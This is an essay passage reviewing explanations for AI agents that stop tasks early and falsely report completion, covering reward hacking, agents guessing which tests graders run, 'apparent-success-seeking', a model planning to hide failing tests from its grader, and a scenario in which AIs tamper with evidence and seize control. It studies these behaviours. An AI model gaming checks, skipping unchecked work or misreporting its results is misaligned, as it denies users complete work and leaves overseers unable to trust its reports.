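An agent that stops once the checked part of its job passes is more like GenProg, whose empty lists passed a sorting test, than like the wolf. Both the agent and GenProg benefit from a gap in the grading. Without a time penalty, the wolf would have no reason to hit the rock, but the agent would still get no reward for doing the unchecked parts. A developer can fix the wolf's behavior by changing the penalty for time or for dying, but fixing the agent's behavior requires a grader that checks the rest of the job.

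One reader of Greenblatt's observations called this "the real answer" after hearing that training environments commonly check only part of the required work. This is hearsay, but if true it would explain a lot, since even a weak length penalty can teach a model to skip the unchecked parts.

A false completion report has no classical counterpart in games whose rules decide when play ends. The Tetris program, for example, could gain nothing by announcing that it had won. The digital organisms that halted in Ofria's test environment come closest, because halting made them appear to copy themselves more slowly than they really did, but the test measured their behavior rather than a report of it. An agent's closing message can be false even when the files show exactly what is missing. The false message helps the agent only if someone trusts it over the files.

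### Reward hacking, or a guess about the grader

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, calls the laziness a form of reward hacking. He told Nolan that models take "the path of least resistance" despite the rules users give them, and that companies train them to save computing power. Aditya Singhal, who works on AI agents at Amazon, told her that human graders first taught models to write at length because long answers looked thorough. Developers then rewarded shorter answers to control costs, and if they do this too much, models do less than users asked.

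Composer's broken calls are good evidence for Bengio's view, since Cursor says that changing the reward fixed the problem. The household agents in *Done, But Not Sure* are harder to explain with that view, since Claude Sonnet 4 worked longer once it got signals that its actions had failed.

Yuqian Fu, in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, argues that agents that stop early aren't exploiting a loophole. While training and evaluating large agents, Fu saw them reason about which tests the evaluation would probably run, write a couple of easy ones, and finish as soon as these passed. They guessed what would pass grading and did just enough to pass, without rewriting the tests or hard-coding the expected answers. Fu says that the behavior tends to get worse as models become more capable, but gives no counts.

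The experiments on o3 support the idea that a model's beliefs about a grader can affect its behavior, because the late checkpoint broke its promise far less often when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. But an agent can cater to a grader only if it suspects that one exists. Fu cites an OpenAI training run in which the share of responses where the model voiced this suspicion rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests but stayed at zero on capability tests. Coding jobs are more like the capability tests. In representative everyday conversations, the share was about 10% for GPT-5 and 4% for GPT-5.1. These rates look too low to explain a failure that Greenblatt saw consistently on large tasks.

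Fu, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, points out that a model may also track its grader without writing about it. The theory could then still be right, but it would be harder to test from transcripts.

Fu and Bengio disagree partly about what "reward hacking" means. If it means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend, then passing a shallow check with unfinished work qualifies, whatever the agent believes. Fu's own example of an easy self-set test comes from MONA, where weak tests directly raised the reward. Their accounts differ more in what would fix the problem. On Bengio's account, training with a grader that checks everything should remove the agent's reason to stop early, while on Fu's the agent must also come to believe that its grader checks everything. Fu reports that better fine-tuning examples, or a crude loop that forces the agent to continue, already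 help a lot, but the examples could be changing either the agent's beliefs or its habits.

### Greenblatt's loose set of drives

In a Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt calls the broader problem apparent-success-seeking, meaning that an AI tries to look as if it has done well, sometimes at the expense of other objectives. Greenblatt attributes much of this behavior to "a kludge of motivations that perform well in training" and doesn't think a single coherent goal produces most of it. On this view, the model isn't deliberately sabotaging the work and may not be aware of what drives its behavior. The main cause would be poor grading of hard-to-check tasks. For example, training may have rewarded models for skipping parts where they might fail visibly and not mentioning the omission.

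The best evidence for this view is that some agents checked their stopping condition, found it unmet and stopped anyway. Greenblatt also describes agents that act as if they were desperate to exit, although their wording doesn't sound desperate.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a comparable state inside three open models. They used everyday stories with no cheating in them to extract a pattern of internal activity that tracks how badly a task is going. This "task badness" rose over the turns before a model cheated on impossible or difficult coding tasks. Subtracting a moderate amount of it reduced cheating in Qwen3.6-27B more effectively than steering against desperation or the sense that a task was impossible.

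The state isn't enough to cause cheating, though. In GPT-OSS-20B, it distinguished runs that cheated from runs that honestly succeeded, but not from runs that honestly failed. Subtracting too much of it made the agent interpret failing tests as passing, which could produce a false completion report without any motive to deceive. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues studied cheating rather than stopping, but a state that builds up with setbacks and works differently in different models would fit well in the kludge Greenblatt describes.

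The weakness of Greenblatt's account is that it posits a loose set of drives, which can fit almost any observation. One critic thought a simpler explanation was enough: the models are trying as hard as they can to do what training would have rewarded. A model with that single aim should respond to new beliefs about its grader on every kind of task. The o3 checkpoints responded more clearly on short Python problems than on realistic exercises, which slightly favors Greenblatt's account.

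Other critics said the examples could reflect either bad motives or lack of skill. Greenblatt concedes that the cause is unclear in many of them.

### Stories and honest mistakes

*LongWriter* gives some support to the idea that early stopping is "narrative completion", a habit learned from pretraining text, because it found that models also learn from examples how much to write. *Let It Go* describes a related failure called narrative lock-in, in which an agent mistakes a fluent, self-consistent account for the true state of its task. The agent then interprets later evidence through that account and often keeps believing it after users correct it. Greenblatt's agents may have had this problem when they accepted shared notes in which a project was marked complete.

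But lock-in isn't specifically about stopping, and it doesn't fit Greenblatt's other observations. An agent locked into the view that it had succeeded should have defended that view, but Opus 4.5 usually admitted at once, when asked, that it hadn't followed all its instructions. A preference for ending tasks also doesn't explain why agents leave out the hard parts in particular.

An agent can stop too early through misjudgment alone, without any motive to quit. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, 17 frontier models averaged 89 minutes per run and passed only 6.4% of tasks, and many runs timed out with the work partly done. Agents with a strong drive to quit should have done so before time ran out. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) likewise cites earlier work in which coding agents stopped only after many unnecessary steps. That agents stop too late as well as too early suggests poor judgment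 more than a drive to quit.

Greenblatt doubts that misjudgment accounts for most of the effect. Agents stopped early despite very explicit instructions to be thorough, and Greenblatt hadn't seen them be unreasonably thorough, which would also be expected if they were misjudging how much work to do. The second reason is now weaker, because a long checklist made Opus 4.6 waste time on needless checks. Misjudgment still can't explain why some agents stopped when they knew their stopping condition was unmet.

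### Are agents that tend to stop safer?

Some of Greenblatt's readers welcomed early stopping. One argued that the drive to stop early makes people safer on balance and that developers shouldn't rush to train it out. Models that settle for "good enough" rather than pursue a goal without limit may be less dangerous, just as something that gets tired seems less dangerous than something that doesn't. A reader of the Redwood Research essay suggested that bluffing might similarly reduce the risk of over-optimization, but wasn't sure which of the two would be worse in the long run.

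Greenblatt doesn't agree that the drive makes AI safer, but doesn't think it adds much risk in its present form either. It matters more as a sign of poor training incentives. Greenblatt tentatively considers it slightly bad overall when current models do less than they could.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes a more careful case for contented AI. Developers might keep an AI safer for a time by satisfying an unintended drive that takes little to satisfy, such as a drive to score well. The AI might then try less hard, but the essay treats this as a drawback to test for and train away. Satiation could also leave a more ambitious goal as the AI's main motive, and it would stop being a safeguard once such AIs were vastly more powerful than people.

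The comparison with tiredness also wrongly assumes that an agent inclined to stop will put little effort into anything else. Claude Opus 4.8 planned to push failing tests out of its grader's view, so it was prepared to do extra work in order to stop. When a reader asked how lazy AIs could carry out a conspiracy, Greenblatt replied that AIs driven to look successful may try extremely hard, and that the worry is about systems far more capable than today's.

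In Greenblatt's scenario, companies train AIs on real work and judge the results over longer and longer periods. The AIs learn to make their work look good for just as long, if necessary by tampering with the evidence. A sufficiently capable AI might eventually take control because that was the most reliable way to secure a good result.

An AI lab employee who replied at length to the Redwood Research essay thought it left out the good news that current AIs don't pursue harmful goals across many situations or strategically subvert their training, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked directly. In the employee's view, their faults are learned heuristics, which are easier to detect than a hidden plan and mostly make the models less useful. The employee concluded that safety researchers put too much effort into studying scheming (an AI secretly working against its overseers) compared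 with finding better ways to supervise AI work.

Greenblatt agreed with much of this but found it less reassuring. Greenblatt had put the chance of scheming at this level of capability at only about 2%, so its absence is weak evidence about the future. Greenblatt was also less sure that no current model games its training, since some OpenAI models had reasoned about their graders fairly consistently. The earlier expectation that companies wouldn't release obviously misaligned models, because the problem would be easy to train away, had proved plainly wrong. Greenblatt now thinks that the technical problem is easier than it seemed and that companies are handling it worse than expected.

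### From ending a run to wanting shutdown

Greenblatt suggests that if length penalties teach models to end their runs, AIs might come to want to stop existing once they have done some version of their task. He compares them to Mr. Meeseeks, a cartoon creature that exists to do one job and longs to disappear afterward. This could matter for AI welfare, if AI systems have any. Some AIs might also seek shutdown, whereas the familiar worry is that they would resist it.

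One reader disagreed and thought that models prefer to keep existing, but in a restful state with no task. Neither of them offered measurements.

Going from ending runs early to seeking shutdown is a large step. A stop action ends a single run, and the same model can start another for someone else a moment later. A length penalty rewards the model for ending the run, not for being switched off, so a preference for shutdown would have to arise by generalization. Greenblatt allows for this possibility, and expects at most a bias toward shutdown when more work wouldn't be worth the effort and against it when it would.

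Behavior at the end of a run can also be misleading about what a model prefers. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* found that models got high hidden scores in the grid game about interruption because they misunderstood the game. Someone who looked only at the scores might have concluded that the models accepted being interrupted.

### Work that is hard to check

Greenblatt is mainly concerned about the effect on work that is hard to judge. As one reader summarized the argument, if a grader can't distinguish success from the appearance of success, training rewards both equally, and the appearance usually takes less work to produce. Companies have commercial reasons to fix the failures that customers notice. AI safety research often produces results that even experts struggle to assess, so AIs may improve at it more slowly than at ordinary programming. Greenblatt calls the resulting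 future "Slopolis", where highly capable AIs do poor work that looks good. It would be especially dangerous if people had already handed safety research over to those AIs.

Having another AI review the work helps but doesn't solve the problem. Greenblatt used prompts and checks tailored to particular failures, which resolved roughly 80% of one aspect of the problem and 50% of another. Those fixes required human judgment, and the reviewers became less reliable when agents had been working to satisfy a similar review.

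The lab employee largely shares this concern, and worries that developers could mishandle the arrival of more powerful AI because their models are bad at tasks such as alignment research. Another reader is more hopeful, noting that much of what is hard to check today becomes easier to check later. For example, a strategy memo is easier to judge after six months, when its predictions have come true or failed, and companies could train on those later judgments. Jackson and colleagues expect something similar for Composer, since users who return to a finished task will judge the complete outcome instead of a single edit.

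Delayed feedback could reveal omissions that a quick check would not. But it would also reward AIs for work that still looks good months later, which is how Greenblatt's takeover scenario begins.
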